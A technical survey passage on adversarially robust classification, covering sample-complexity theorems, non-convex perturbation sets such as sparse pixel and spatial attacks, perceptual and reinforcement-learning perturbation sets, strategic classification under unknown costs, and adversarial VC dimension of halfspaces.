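If 20 examples out of 10,000 determine the vote, the bound at 95 percent confidence is 1.9 percent. The proof does not require the robust losses of the whole class to converge uniformly, or assume anything about the shape of U(x).

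The number of examples required is of order v·v*/ε, up to logarithmic factors, or v·v*/ε² if no member of the class is perfectly robust. For halfspaces, v* is proportional to v. In general, v* can be almost 2^(v+1), so when the VC dimension v is 10, v·v* can be about 20,000.

### Optimal learners

Finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. Suppose the class contains every possible classifier, and the adversary can replace any input with any other. Only the two constant classifiers can be robust, and if one of them is perfectly robust, the learner can identify it from a single example. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) give a less extreme example in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, with infinitely many features, of which the adversary can change all but d. Halfspaces on these features have infinite VC dimension, but the learner can discard the features the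 adversary can change and needs only about d examples.

The same paper shows that the 2019 learner can be far from optimal because, like adversarial training, it considers only the perturbations of training examples. In one example, there are many pairs of inputs, each with one input labelled "yes", one labelled "no", and a third point between them. For each pair, a coin toss decides which one of the two inputs the adversary can move to the middle point. A learner that knows all the perturbation sets can give each middle point the label of the input that can reach it, without seeing any data. A learner that knows only the sets of its training examples has to guess for every pair it has not seen. With m examples and 3m pairs, its average robust risk is at least 1/6.

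Montasser and colleagues propose a learner that uses a graph. Each vertex is a data set of n labelled examples that some member of the class labels robustly. An edge joins two data sets that differ in one example, if the two differing examples have opposite labels and their perturbation sets share a point z. When the adversary presents z, the learner cannot tell which of the two examples z came from, so it must choose a label. This choice gives the edge a direction. If these choices mislabel perturbations of at most t examples in each data set, the learner's expected robust risk is at most t/n. The learner picks the directions that minimize the largest number of such examples in any data set.

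If some member of the class is perfectly robust, the learner's worst-case expected risk with 2n − 1 examples is at most four times that of any other learner with n examples. The graph also gives a dimension that is finite exactly when the class is robustly learnable, and that determines how many examples are needed, up to logarithmic factors. The perturbation sets affect the graph only by determining which data sets a classifier can label robustly and which pairs of examples the adversary can make indistinguishable.

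For halfspaces in d dimensions, the known upper bound on this dimension is of order d² for arbitrary perturbation sets and of order d for the usual norm balls, ignoring logarithmic factors. Convex balls of a fixed shape therefore seem to have an advantage, but it may come only from the method of proof, since Montasser and colleagues believe that a bound proportional to the VC dimension holds for all perturbation sets.

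### Finite perturbation sets

Proper learning works for every class of finite VC dimension if every perturbation set has at most k points. A finite set with more than one point is never convex, so this condition excludes the sets that most other theory assumes. The condition holds, for example, when an adversary has one sticker and can put it in only a few places.

Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, prove that the robust loss converges uniformly with a number of examples of order

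(k log k · v + log(1/δ))/ε².

If each input has k perturbations, listed in some order, then each position in the list defines its own class of losses. The robust loss is the largest of the k losses. The number of patterns it can produce on a sample is at most the product of the numbers that the k classes can produce. The class of robust losses therefore has VC dimension below 2k·log₂(3k)·v, where v bounds the VC dimension of each of the k classes.

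The product counts combinations that cannot occur, because it allows a different classifier at each position. Treating all the perturbed versions as one larger data set avoids this and gives a factor of only log k. For k = 8 and v = 10, the bound on the VC dimension of the robust losses falls from 733 to 73. However, the bound of Attias and colleagues also holds for every weighted mixture of classifiers in the class.

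### Comparison with a slightly larger radius

A finite set can replace the infinitely many points in a ball if the learner is compared with a slightly more lenient benchmark. In tolerant learning, the learner's robust risk at radius r must be within ε of the best robust risk that the class achieves at the larger radius (1 + γ)r. The halfspace algorithm for noisy labels has a guarantee of this kind, with γ = 1.

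*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) gives a simple method for the case where some member of the class is perfectly robust at the larger radius. The method runs robust empirical risk minimization at that radius to get a classifier ĥ, then labels each input z by the majority of ĥ's predictions in the ball of radius γr around z. In the class on which proper learners failed, the classifiers erred only at isolated points, and the majority vote removes such errors.

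To see why the method works in general, suppose the smoothed classifier is wrong at some z within distance r of x. Then ĥ is wrong on at least half of the small ball around z, which lies inside the ball of radius (1 + γ)r around x. In d dimensions, ĥ is therefore wrong on at least a fraction

½ · (γ/(1 + γ))ᵈ

of the larger ball. For d = 2 and γ = 0.1, this is 0.4 percent. A finite set of test points is enough to detect every error region of that size, so the bound for finite perturbation sets applies. The test points appear only in the proof, and the learner never has to find them.

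Up to further logarithmic factors, the number of examples is of order v·(log v + d log(1 + 1/γ))/ε. This is linear in the VC dimension v, whereas the 2019 bound can be exponential in v. The number of examples also grows with the dimension of the data, d. For colour images of 3,072 numbers and γ = 0.1, the term d log(1 + 1/γ) is about 7,400.

A variant replaces smoothing with a grid and also works when no classifier is perfectly robust. It trains against the grid points in each larger ball, then gives every input the label of its nearest grid point. If a perturbed input z is at most r from a training point x, and the grid point nearest z is at most γr from z, then by the triangle inequality that grid point is within (1 + γ)r of x, so it was included in training.

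This argument uses only distances, so it extends to any metric space of bounded doubling dimension. A space has doubling dimension at most D if every ball can be covered by 2ᴰ balls of half its radius. The number of grid points per ball is then finite, and its logarithm grows like D log(1 + 1/γ). The balls need not be convex. For points in the plane whose coordinates differ by a and b, √|a| + √|b| is a distance whose balls are four-pointed stars. Its doubling dimension is finite because halving the radius divides a star's area by 16. Tolerant learning therefore works for these stars as well as for discs.

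Ashtiani and colleagues prove that, even with tolerance, proper learners can fail when the perturbation sets are Euclidean balls and the class has VC dimension 1. They call their own learner "almost proper" because it outputs a smoothed member of the class.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues obtain a proper learner by restricting the classifiers instead of the perturbation sets. They call a class regular if, roughly, every input lies in some ball where the classifier gives every point the same label, which rules out failures at isolated points. For regular classes, robust training on sets enlarged by a distance γ works for arbitrary perturbation sets of bounded diameter. The number of examples needed is again linear in v and d, up to logarithms. Halfspaces are regular, so a little tolerance overcomes the failure with the arcs.

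### Unknown budgets and nested sets

All these learners need to know the perturbation sets, at least for the training examples. Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, assume only that the true sets belong to a known family. Such a family is nested if, for any two of its members, one allows every perturbation that the other does.

For any single cost, the perturbation sets at different budgets are nested, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. This is true of the number of changed pixels as well as of Euclidean distance. So the result of Lechner and colleagues covers a learner that knows the cost but not the budget, whether or not the cost is convex.

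Finite VC dimension v is enough for robust learning if some member of the class is perfectly robust at the true budget. The learner adapts the 2019 compression method, replacing each call to robust empirical risk minimization with a search for the largest budget at which some classifier is robust on the chosen examples. This budget is at least as large as the true one, so the classifier is also robust on those examples at the true budget. If the budget is a number with b binary digits, a binary search finds it in about b steps. The learner uses on the order of v·2ᵛ·log(1/δ)/ε training examples.

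The learner can fail when no classifier is perfectly robust. Suppose 40 percent of the data lie at 0 with the label "yes" and 60 percent lie at 1 with the label "no", and the class consists of thresholds that predict "yes" to the left of a cutoff. If the adversary cannot move the points, a cutoff between them makes no errors. If the adversary can move each point by 1, that classifier fails on all the data, while predicting "no" everywhere fails on only 40 percent. The training data are the same in both cases, but no classifier is close to the best in both.

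Learning can fail when the perturbation sets may come from either of two nested families, even if a perfectly robust classifier exists. For example, the adversary may be able to move the point at 0 right by up to 0.9, or the point at 1 left by the same amount. Each possibility requires a different label at 0.5, and the learner cannot tell from the data which is true. In both examples, Lechner and colleagues solve the problem by letting the learner query an attacker, who either confirms that a classifier is robust at a given input or returns a perturbation that fools it. These queries make learning possible for a single nested family in general, and for a finite union of nested families when some classifier is perfectly robust.

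### Losses that ignore rare perturbations

One can also relax the loss. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2023) draws perturbations at random from a fixed distribution and lets p be the fraction that fool the classifier on a given example. Two losses, both more lenient than the robust loss, tolerate a small fraction ρ of such perturbations. The first jumps from 0 to 1 when p exceeds ρ, while the second rises gradually as min(p/ρ, 1). With ρ = 0.05 and p = 0.04, the first is 0 and the second is 0.8.

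This difference determines whether proper learning is possible. With the loss that jumps, there are classes of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn, even when the perturbations are uniform over an ordinary norm ball. Empirical risk minimization works with the gradual loss for every class of finite VC dimension and every set of perturbations. The fraction p is an average of ordinary 0-1 losses, and averaging over perturbations does not make a class better at fitting random noise. Dividing by ρ increases differences by a factor of at most 1/ρ, which multiplies the number of examples needed by about 1/ρ².

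The gradual loss lies between the other two:

1[p > ρ] ≤ min(p/ρ, 1) ≤ ordinary robust loss,

where 1[p > ρ] is the loss that jumps. Raman and colleagues use this to prove a guarantee for ordinary robust empirical risk minimization. With a number of examples of order v/(ρ²ε²), up to logarithms, the trained classifier withstands all but a fraction ρ of the perturbations on nearly as much of the data as the best classifier in the class withstands all of them. This holds for any distribution over the perturbations that is fixed in advance. It gives little protection against an attacker who searches for the remaining fraction, which is what most attacks on neural networks do.

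### The objection that these learners are impractical

Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that their 2019 learner might not be practical. It calls robust empirical risk minimization about mᵛ times for m training examples, or 10³⁰ times when m = 1,000 and v = 10. The optimal learner uses a graph that can be infinite. Attias and colleagues' algorithm needs only ordinary empirical risk minimization, but its guarantee requires more than 800,000 rounds for 1,000 examples with eight perturbations each and a target accuracy of 0.1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues object to both the exponential number of examples and the complicated learning rules. Raman and colleagues add that proper learners are simpler to implement and closer to practice, where developers train one neural network by gradient descent and then use it.

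One reply is that the 2019 theorem can guide the search for learning methods even if nobody runs its algorithm. Montasser and colleagues suggest trying ensemble methods such as bagging, which trains several models on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. They leave open whether proper learners fail for any neural networks of practical interest.

A stronger reply is that some improper methods need little extra computation. The method of Ashtiani and colleagues adds one smoothing step to ordinary robust training. Randomized smoothing, which developers already apply to neural networks, also takes a vote over points around each input. The exact majority over a ball takes a lot of computation in high dimensions, but random sampling can estimate it.

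Even these simpler methods assume that robust empirical risk minimization is possible, and their theorems bound the number of examples needed, not the computing time. In the maximum cut example, finding a halfspace's worst case remains NP-hard no matter how many examples the learner has.

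## The view that real perturbations are not convex

Most of these theorems allow perturbation sets of any shape but do not provide a way to search them. In practice, researchers have favoured norm balls because they are easy to search. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) notes that the ℓ∞ ball, which limits the change to each pixel, is the common choice because a simple formula gives the point in the ball nearest to any input. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, say that researchers have mostly studied ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls because convexity makes both theory and algorithms easier.

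Neither reason concerns what attackers do. Zhong and Liu give the physical examples of broken pixels on an LED screen and stickers on road signs, which change a few pixels by a lot. Someone attacking a text may swap whole words for synonyms. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) add that closeness in norm is sufficient but not necessary for two images to look alike. For example, if an image consists of alternating black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting the stripes over by one pixel changes every pixel as much as possible. The shifted image looks the same as the original, but the average of the two is plain grey.

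### Projected gradient training

The standard way to search a perturbation set is projected gradient ascent. It starts from some z in U(x) and repeats

z ← Π(z + α·s(g)),

where g is the gradient of the loss at z, s turns the gradient into a step that suits the norm, α is the step size and Π replaces a point by the nearest point of U(x). Training then adjusts the model to lower its loss at the final z.

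For the ℓ∞ ball, s takes the sign of each coordinate and Π clips each coordinate to its limits. Suppose each pixel of the two-pixel image (0.6, 0.3) can change by at most 0.1, and the step size is 0.04. If darkening both pixels raises the loss, the search moves to (0.56, 0.26) and then (0.52, 0.22). The next step would reach (0.48, 0.18), which the projection clips to the corner (0.5, 0.2).

Convexity matters in the projection. A closed convex set has exactly one nearest point to any y, because the midpoint of two nearest points would also be in the set and would be closer. Projection also never increases the distance between two points. Let p and p′ be the projections of y and y′. The segment from p to p′ lies in the set, and no point on it is closer to y than p is, so (y − p)·(p′ − p) ≤ 0. Adding the same inequality with the roles swapped gives

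‖p − p′‖² ≤ (y − y′)·(p − p′) ≤ ‖y − y′‖·‖p − p′‖,

and therefore ‖p − p′‖ ≤ ‖y − y′‖. If y′ is the best perturbation, which projection leaves where it is, this means that projecting never takes the search farther from it.

The plus sign has neither property. Suppose the adversary may change only one of two pixels, by up to 0.1. The displacement (0.05, 0.05) then has two nearest points in the set, (0.05, 0) and (0, 0.05). Suppose also that the loss rises by δ₁ + 5δ₂, so the best displacement is (0, 0.1). If the search starts at (0.1, 0) and moves by 0.01 times the gradient, it reaches (0.11, 0.05), and its distance to the best displacement falls from 0.141 to 0.121. But the nearest point of the plus sign is (0.1, 0), so the projection undoes every step and the search stays where it started. On the diamond, which is the convex hull of the plus sign, the same step leads to (0.08, 0.02), and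 four more reach (0, 0.1). The loss is linear, so the failure comes from the shape of the set, although a step three times as long would have jumped to the other arm.

A neural network's loss is usually not concave, even over a convex set, so the search can still stop at a poor local maximum. Engstrom and colleagues cite earlier work that found empirically that the local maxima in a norm ball tend to have similar losses, and projected gradient training relies on this finding.

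### Rotations and translations

This finding does not carry over to rotations and translations. Engstrom and colleagues let the adversary rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10 percent of its size in each direction. They searched these transformations in three ways: 200 steps of gradient ascent, the worst of ten random transformations, and a grid search over all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. The table gives the accuracy of networks with standard training on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger ones (ImageNet).

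| Accuracy (%) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| Gradient search | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid search | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

The CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy is below 3 percent. Gradient search alone would have put it at 63 percent, but ten random guesses gave a much closer estimate.

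Describing rotations and shifts by a few parameters makes the search set convex but leaves a loss that is hard to maximize. The rotated and shifted images do not form a convex set, but the angle and two shifts range over a box, and projecting onto a box only takes clipping. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss as a function of these three parameters, they found many low local maxima and, for MNIST, large flat regions. The angles that fool a classifier form a set with gaps.

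*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms that grid search finds the most adversarial examples, and reports that a finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowers accuracy only slightly. But grids become impractical as the number of parameters grows. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) uses a norm ball over six parameters, which also cover cropping and scaling. A grid with ten values for each parameter would have a million combinations, and the paper's attack uses gradients instead.

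Searching even the grid of 775 transformations is too slow for training. Engstrom and colleagues therefore trained on the worst of ten random transformations of each image, which took about six times as long as ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy under grid search to 69 percent, compared with 59 percent for training on one random transformation per image. Sampling from a slightly wider range and taking a majority vote over random transformations of each test image raised accuracy to 82 percent. On ImageNet, training on one random transformation per image barely helped (33 percent), while training on the worst of ten and voting reached 56 percent.

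Training on an ℓ∞ ball gave almost no protection against grid search. The CIFAR-10 network trained this way had 6 percent accuracy, and the MNIST network had 1 percent, compared with 26 percent for the MNIST network with standard training.

### Changes to a few pixels

An adversary who may change up to k pixels to any value has an ℓ0 budget, and the set of allowed perturbations is not convex. There are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 pixels in a 1,024-pixel CIFAR-10 image, so a grid search is infeasible. Plain projection keeps the k largest changes and tends to get stuck, as on the plus sign that the set forms in two dimensions when k = 1.

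Zhong and Liu's attack, sparse projected gradient descent (sPGD), separates the values of the changed pixels from their locations. The values lie in a box, so ordinary projected gradient steps work for them. To choose the locations, the attack gives every pixel a continuous score, updates the scores by gradient ascent, and changes the k pixels with the highest scores. Small updates often leave the top k the same, so the attack draws new random scores if it has not succeeded and the locations have not changed for three steps. To model stickers, it can instead use the scores to choose where to place whole patches.

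They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 against 20 steps of this attack and tested them with sparse-AutoAttack. Sparse-AutoAttack combines two versions of sPGD with a random search, and counts an image as broken if any of the three succeeds. The table compares the results with those of other models when the adversary may change 20 pixels.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
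|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ ball (four models) | 84.6–92.4 | 5.3–6.7 |
| ℓ2 ball (four models) | 89.8–95.2 | 4.9–14.1 |
| ℓ1 ball (two models) | 76.2–80.7 | 16.8–16.9 |
| Few pixels, plain projection (two models) | 77.5–90.0 | 2.4–4.5 |
| Few pixels, sPGD | 84.5 | 36.2 |
| Few pixels, sPGD with the TRADES loss | 89.8 | 61.7 |

The TRADES loss balances accuracy on unaltered images against agreement between the predictions for each image and its perturbed version. The comparison is not controlled, since some models use larger networks or extra data. Still, the two models trained on the correct, non-convex set with a poor search did worse than those trained on an ℓ1 ball, which is convex. Training on the non-convex set helped only when the search was better.

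Running twenty attack steps per training update takes a lot of computation. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) reports that using a single step instead lowers accuracy under attack from 36.2 to 0.0 percent for plain sPGD training and from 61.7 to 31.0 percent with the TRADES loss. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the model learns to withstand only the weak attack it trains on.

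In ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training, catastrophic overfitting comes from perturbations of the wrong size. To test whether this also holds for sparse perturbations, Zhong and colleagues took a network trained with one-step attacks and scaled those attacks down by various factors. The network's accuracy was 78 percent on unaltered images, at least 69 percent at every scale they tried, and 90 percent against the full-size attack. Yet sparse-AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero. They conclude that the one-step attack mainly chooses the wrong pixels, which rescaling can't fix.

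The training loss is also unusually rough. A tiny change to the model can move the worst-case perturbation to different pixels, which makes the training gradient jump. Zhong and colleagues bound the size of the jump by an expression that grows with the distance between the two perturbations. At the usual training budgets for CIFAR-10, two allowed perturbations are at most 1 apart in Euclidean distance for the ℓ2 ball, 3.5 for ℓ∞, 6.9 for ℓ1 and 26.8 for ℓ0. An upper bound does not show that such jumps happen, but they also measured the curvature of the training loss and found it sharper in the ℓ0 case than in the other three, even when the adversary could change only one pixel.

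Their remedy smooths the loss and leaves the perturbation set unchanged. It uses soft labels, which spread some probability over the other classes, and a weighted average of the losses on unaltered and perturbed images. In one-step training, the weighted average alone gave only 2.6 percent accuracy under attack, while soft labels from the model's past predictions gave 29.3 percent. The full method, which combines the TRADES loss, these soft labels and random noise, reached 63.0 percent after 50 minutes of training. 20-step training with the same additions reached 65.5 percent but took over five hours. Even 20-step training collapsed unless each attack stopped as soon as it fooled the model.

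Part of the measured robustness was due to weak attacks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) retests the two 2024 models from the table with a search that uses the gradient to suggest which pixels to swap, but makes a swap only if it brings the model closer to an error. On the TRADES model, sPGD alone leaves at least 80 percent of the images still classified correctly, sparse-AutoAttack leaves 61.3 percent and the new search leaves 58.0 percent. When the new search accepts every suggestion, as sPGD does, it leaves 87.2 percent. Training against sPGD seems to have made the gradient misleading, because on both models the pixels the gradient ranks highest tend to be the worse ones to swap.

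A gradient predicts the effect of small changes, but replacing a pixel is a large change. For one pixel with three colour channels, the prediction can be off by up to 3λ/2, where λ limits how fast the gradient changes. If each channel may change by only 8/255, a common ℓ∞ limit, the same bound is about a thousand times smaller. This advantage of small norm balls comes more from their size than from their convexity.

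Another approach, *σ-zero* (2024), replaces the pixel count with a smooth approximation, the sum of δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ) over all coordinates. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. This allows gradient search but doesn't make the set convex. In the 2026 tests on nine other CIFAR-10 models, σ-zero failed to fool the models on 19 to 37 percent of the images, compared with 5 to 14 percent for sparse-AutoAttack. However, σ-zero searches for the fewest pixels that fool a model, not for the best attack with a given number of pixels.

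All these figures are upper limits on robustness, since a better attack could lower them again. *FocusBranch* (2026) instead tries to prove that networks are robust to few-pixel changes. It uses branch and bound, which divides the possibilities into groups and tries to rule out each group as a whole.

### Perceptual distances

If what matters is whether a person would notice a change, the natural cost is a measure of visual difference. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS, which compares two images by the activations they produce inside a trained neural network. If φ(x) denotes these activations, suitably scaled, the perturbation set is

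U(x) = {z : ‖φ(z) − φ(x)‖ ≤ ε}.

This is a ball in the space of activations, but because φ is not linear, the corresponding images need not form a convex set. For example, if φ(t) = t², x = 1 and ε = 0.21, the set is two separate intervals, one around 1 and the other around −1.

No simple formula gives the nearest point of such a set. A search can do without one by maximizing

ℓ(h(z), y) − λ·max(0, ‖φ(z) − φ(x)‖ − ε),

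which charges the adversary only for going over budget. This resembles the robust surrogate of Sinha and colleagues, except that perturbations within the budget are free. The price λ has to be high enough. If the loss in the example is t, the largest allowed value is t = 1.1. With λ = 0.25 the maximum is at t = 2, far outside the set, but with λ = 1 it is exactly at 1.1. Unlike a projection, the penalty needs only the gradient of φ. It does not remove the other difficulty, since gradient ascent can still stop at a local maximum.

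*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* concludes that this set closely approximates the set of changes people cannot see, and that training on it produces defences that generalize to kinds of attack not used in training. These defences still depend on how well LPIPS matches human vision.

*DASH* (2025) builds perceptual attacks by combining, in stages, several existing norm-bounded attacks, whose perturbation sets are convex. It adjusts their weights to cause errors while keeping visual distortion low. Its success rate was up to about 20 percent higher than that of AdvAD, an earlier perceptual attack, and its images were visually closer to the originals by three standard measures. So norm-bounded attacks can help find perturbations even when a norm poorly describes which ones to allow.

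### Non-uniform sets in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from the rewards it receives. An adversary may falsify what the agent observes, such as a robot's joint angles and speeds, without changing the robot's true state. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) write in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* that earlier work commonly limits the error in every observed number to the same amount in every state. In a simulated hopping robot, they added 0.3 to one observed number at a time. Falsifying the height of the torso cut the total reward from 3,548 to 1,501, but falsifying its angle cut it only to 3,469. A limit of 0.3 on every number therefore allows some errors that barely change the reward and others that more than halve it.

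Their method gives each observed number its own limit and recalculates the limits in every state the policy reaches. It looks for the widest limits for which the worst attack lowers the policy's discounted return, a total that gives later rewards less weight, by at most a chosen amount β. Solving this exactly is intractable, because an attack also changes which states the policy visits later. Chen and colleagues approximate the local effect of an attack by a quadratic function, penalize attacks that greatly change the policy's actions, and replace the quadratic by a simpler upper bound that treats each observed number separately. The limit on number i is then

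rᵢ = (κ − |gᵢ|)/Mᵢ,

where gᵢ measures how strongly a small error in that number affects performance, Mᵢ bounds the curvature, and κ is a constant that depends on β. If κ = 1 and M = 4 for two numbers, the one with g = 0.2 gets a limit of 0.2 and the one with g = 0.8 gets 0.05.

The experiments tested policies from four training methods in three simulated robots against four attacks. With a uniform limit of 0.1, the worst drop in return on one robot ranged from 1.4 to 253.5, depending on how the policy had been trained. With the new limits and β = 20, it ranged from 4.2 to 19.9. The drop stayed within β in 77 percent of the 48 combinations of robot, training method and β. In some of the other combinations, it exceeded 100 when β was 40.

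These sets are still boxes, and so convex. Chen and colleagues leave correlations between the observed numbers to future work, and they use the sets only to evaluate finished policies, not to train them. The recent change in this field is therefore toward convex sets with better proportions. The limits also shrink where a policy is fragile, which helps locate its weak points but means that two policies are not tested under the same limits.

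### When the assumed cost is wrong

The proportions of a perturbation set can matter as much as whether it is convex. In strategic classification, a small error in the assumed cost can be disastrous even if every perturbation set is convex.

Suppose half of a lender's applicants are unqualified and have a score of 0, and the other half are qualified and have a score of 0.1. The lender believes that applicants will raise their scores by up to 1 to get a loan, and sets the threshold at 1.05. If the lender is right, the qualified applicants reach the threshold, the unqualified ones don't, and every decision is correct. If applicants can raise their scores by 1.1, everyone gets a loan, and if they can raise them by only 0.9, nobody does. In both cases, half the decisions are wrong. Even an arbitrarily small error in the assumed cost can have this effect if the two groups' scores are close enough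 together.

*One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2024) proves a general version for linear classifiers. Its costs are increasing functions of a norm, with a matrix that sets the cost of moving in each direction. For any two costs with different matrices and any ε between 0 and ½, there is a data distribution on which each cost has a perfect classifier. But on that distribution, any classifier that is perfect under the first cost has error ε under the second, and any classifier that is perfect under the second has error 1 − ε under the first, so at ε = ½ both errors equal that of random guessing.

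This distribution is a worst case, so Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also study two equally common classes with normally distributed features. Let m be the distance from each class's centre to the midpoint between them, σ the standard deviation, and e the error in the learner's estimate of how far people can move in the direction from one centre to the other. Using the wrong cost then adds

Φ(m/σ) − ½[Φ((m − e)/σ) + Φ((m + e)/σ)]

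to the error rate, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With m = 2σ, the best classifier is wrong 2.3 percent of the time. The error rate rises to 8 percent if e = σ and to 25 percent if e = 2σ. Such misjudgments come easily when moving is cheap. If a unit of movement costs 0.01 and the learner assumes 0.02, the learner expects people to move half as far as they can.

Overestimating how far people can move is no safer, because some movement helps. In the lending example, qualified applicants need to reach the threshold. Strategic classification therefore differs from a purely hostile attack, where a model that is robust on a larger set is also robust on every smaller set inside it. Because of this difference, the theorem does not prove that norm balls fail against attackers. It also compares only costs that come from the same norm, so it does not measure the harm of replacing a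 non-convex set with a convex one.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld train against a range of plausible costs, using algorithms that alternate between finding the worst cost for the current classifier and improving the classifier against it. They add a penalty on the dual norm of the weights, which makes the classifier's side of the problem convex, and prove that the trained classifier approaches the one with the best worst-case performance.

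### Norm balls as a minimum test

Defenders of norm balls can accept most of this and still use them. Images within a small enough norm ball of the original look the same to a person, so a classifier should get them all right, whatever other perturbations it must also withstand. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) says a model that fails against even the one-step ℓ∞ attack "cannot be considered robust in any meaningful sense."

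That argument assumes the attacker can make every change in the ball. Someone with a few stickers cannot slightly alter every pixel of a sign, so a model could fail the ℓ∞ test and still be safe from stickers. Passing the test is also weak evidence of robustness to other attacks. Engstrom and colleagues found that ℓ∞-trained networks were still vulnerable to rotated inputs.

Norm balls also make defences easier to compare. Defences must face the same attacks to be comparable, and a norm and a radius completely specify an ℓ∞ test, whereas a perceptual test depends on a particular network and the limits of Chen and colleagues depend on the policy under test. Even when researchers agree on the set, weak attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. Defensive distillation, an early defence, seemed to reduce the success rate of attacks to 0.5 percent, until a stronger attack by Carlini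 and Wagner succeeded every time.

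## First dispute: does convexity give uniform convergence?

Cullina and colleagues proved that halfspaces need no more data for uniform convergence with an adversary than without one, provided that the perturbation sets are copies of one convex set. Convexity does not explain this result, which also holds for halfspaces without it. For other classes, uniform convergence can fail even when every perturbation set is a disc.

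### The theorem for halfspaces

Let U(x) = x + B for each input x, where the set B of displacements is bounded, closed, convex and origin-symmetric, like a norm ball. Cullina and colleagues prove that halfspaces in d dimensions then have adversarial VC dimension d + 1, the same as their ordinary VC dimension. This means that d + 1 is the largest number of labelled examples on which halfspaces can realize every pattern of robust losses. They model the adversary as adding a third answer, "always wrong", which a classifier gives at x whenever it assigns both labels to points in U(x). For a halfspace, the inputs that get this answer form a strip along the boundary.

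To prove the upper bound, let mᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ − b) be the margin of example i, with yᵢ = 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The adversary can lower every margin by s = σ_B(w), so the halfspace is right on all of U(xᵢ) exactly when mᵢ > s. (Points on the boundary count as errors.)

Take n examples, with n greater than d + 1. The list of margins (m₁, …, mₙ) depends linearly on the d + 1 numbers in w and b, so it always lies in a subspace of dimension at most d + 1. Some nonzero vector u is therefore orthogonal to it:

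u₁m₁ + … + uₙmₙ = 0 for every halfspace.

We can choose the sign of u so that its entries sum to at least 0, so at least one entry is positive. No halfspace can be right on exactly the examples with uᵢ > 0. If one were, every term uᵢ(mᵢ − s) would be at least 0 and some would be positive, so their sum would be positive. But the sum equals −s(u₁ + … + uₙ), which is at most 0.

For three "yes" examples at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, u = (1, −2, 1). The impossible pattern is classifying the two outer examples correctly and the middle one incorrectly.

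The lower bound uses the origin and the d points at distance R along the coordinate axes, all labelled "yes". For any pattern of errors on these points, some halfspace has a margin of −1 on the points in the pattern and 1 on the rest. Each of its weights is at most 2/R in absolute value, so when R is large enough, s is less than 1 and the adversary cannot change the pattern.

Each assumption about B has a different role:

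- **Boundedness** is needed for the lower bound. If B contains a whole subspace V, the dimension falls to d + 1 − dim V. For example, if the adversary can change the first of two pixels without limit, every halfspace that uses this pixel is wrong on every example. Only thresholds on the second pixel are still useful, and the dimension is 2 instead of 3.
- **Symmetry** makes s the same for "yes" and "no" examples.
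- **Closedness** ensures that the adversary can reach the worst perturbation, and affects only ties at the boundary.
- **Convexity** does not appear in the argument above. Cullina and colleagues use it to turn B into a seminorm, with which they measure the distance to the boundary.

They also give a second proof, which does use convexity. It covers any classifier whose "yes" and "no" regions are both convex, including the hemispaces with irregular boundaries. In the earlier example with three "yes" points, a classifier that is right on every perturbation of 0 and 2 labels both δ and 2 + δ "yes" for each allowed perturbation δ. Because its "yes" region is convex, it must also label their midpoint, 1 + δ, "yes", so it is right on every perturbation of 1 as well.

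If the example at 2 has the label "no" instead, the proof also needs B to be symmetric. Suppose a classifier is right on every perturbation of 1 and 2 but wrong at 0 + δ. It answers "no" at δ and 2 − δ, and therefore at their midpoint, 1, where it should answer "yes". In higher dimensions, the classifier can be wrong on several examples, each at a different perturbation. The proof then shifts the other examples by a weighted average of these perturbations, which stays in B because B is convex.

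### The same bound without convexity

If B is compact (closed and bounded) and symmetric but not convex, its convex hull is also compact and symmetric. Every halfspace has the same robust loss under B as under its hull, so the theorem also applies to B. Halfspaces in the plane therefore have adversarial VC dimension 3 whether the adversary's displacements form a disc, a plus sign or a four-pointed star.

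Symmetry is not essential either. For any compact B, the robust margin of an example (x, y) is

y(w·x − b) − σ_B(−yw).

This is a combination of d + 2 fixed functions of (x, y): the products yx₁, …, yx_d, a function that is 1 on "yes" examples and 0 on "no" examples, and one that does the reverse. Their coefficients are w₁, …, w_d, −b − σ_B(−w) and b − σ_B(w). By the same orthogonal-vector argument, the signs of functions from a k-dimensional space cannot realize every pattern on more than k examples, so the adversarial VC dimension is at most d + 2.

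Moving the threshold lowers this to d + 1. Let

s = ½[σ_B(w) + σ_B(−w)] and b′ = b + ½[σ_B(−w) − σ_B(w)].

The halfspace classifies every point of U(x) correctly exactly when y(w·x − b′) > s, which is the same condition as for a symmetric set. Here s is half the width of B in the direction w. Since s is never negative, the earlier proof applies unchanged.

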